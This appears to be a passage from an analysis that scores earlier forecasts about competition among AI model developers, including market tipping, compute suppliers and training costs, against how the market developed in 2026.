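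| The market tips to one or a few developers (Korinek and Vipra) | Not yet. Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue, and ChatGPT lost share to Gemini |
| Better models speed up the leader's next one (Korinek and Vipra) | Possibly right, but the leaders kept overtaking one another |
| Owners of complementary assets keep newcomers in a minor role (Azoulay and colleagues) | Wrong about models and revenue, largely right about profit |
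| Data feedback loops favour laggards (Gans) | Untested. Gemini gained ground, but nothing ties this to its data |

Of the forecasts that failed, Azoulay and colleagues' is the most instructive. Anthropic rented its chips and had no platform of its own, yet it reached first place in both capability and revenue. This was partly because the owners of complementary assets competed to supply it. Amazon, Google and later SpaceX rented it computing capacity, and none of them could have kept it out of the market alone. As the theory predicts, however, these suppliers earned much of what Anthropic's customers paid.

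It is harder to judge whether the market is tipping toward a few dominant companies. Six developers were close together in July 2026, but in late October Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the index. A year in which two companies swap the lead could fit either a lasting duopoly or open competition, and OpenAI's heavy losses look rather like those in the early years of the platform markets that Korinek and Vipra had in mind.

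Sernau's "no moat" memo of 2023 correctly predicted that free models would become good enough for much work, but it was wrong to predict that few customers would pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* made a stronger version of that prediction in March 2026, claiming that companies built on their own large models were losing out to those that build applications. Anthropic's revenue then grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third.

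In April 2024 Dario Amodei expected a single training run to cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. This was too high, as GPT-4.5 probably cost $400–500 million and GPT-5 took less compute. But his estimate was roughly right for the total cost of staying at the frontier, since OpenAI's projected spending on all research and development compute in 2025 was about $9 billion.
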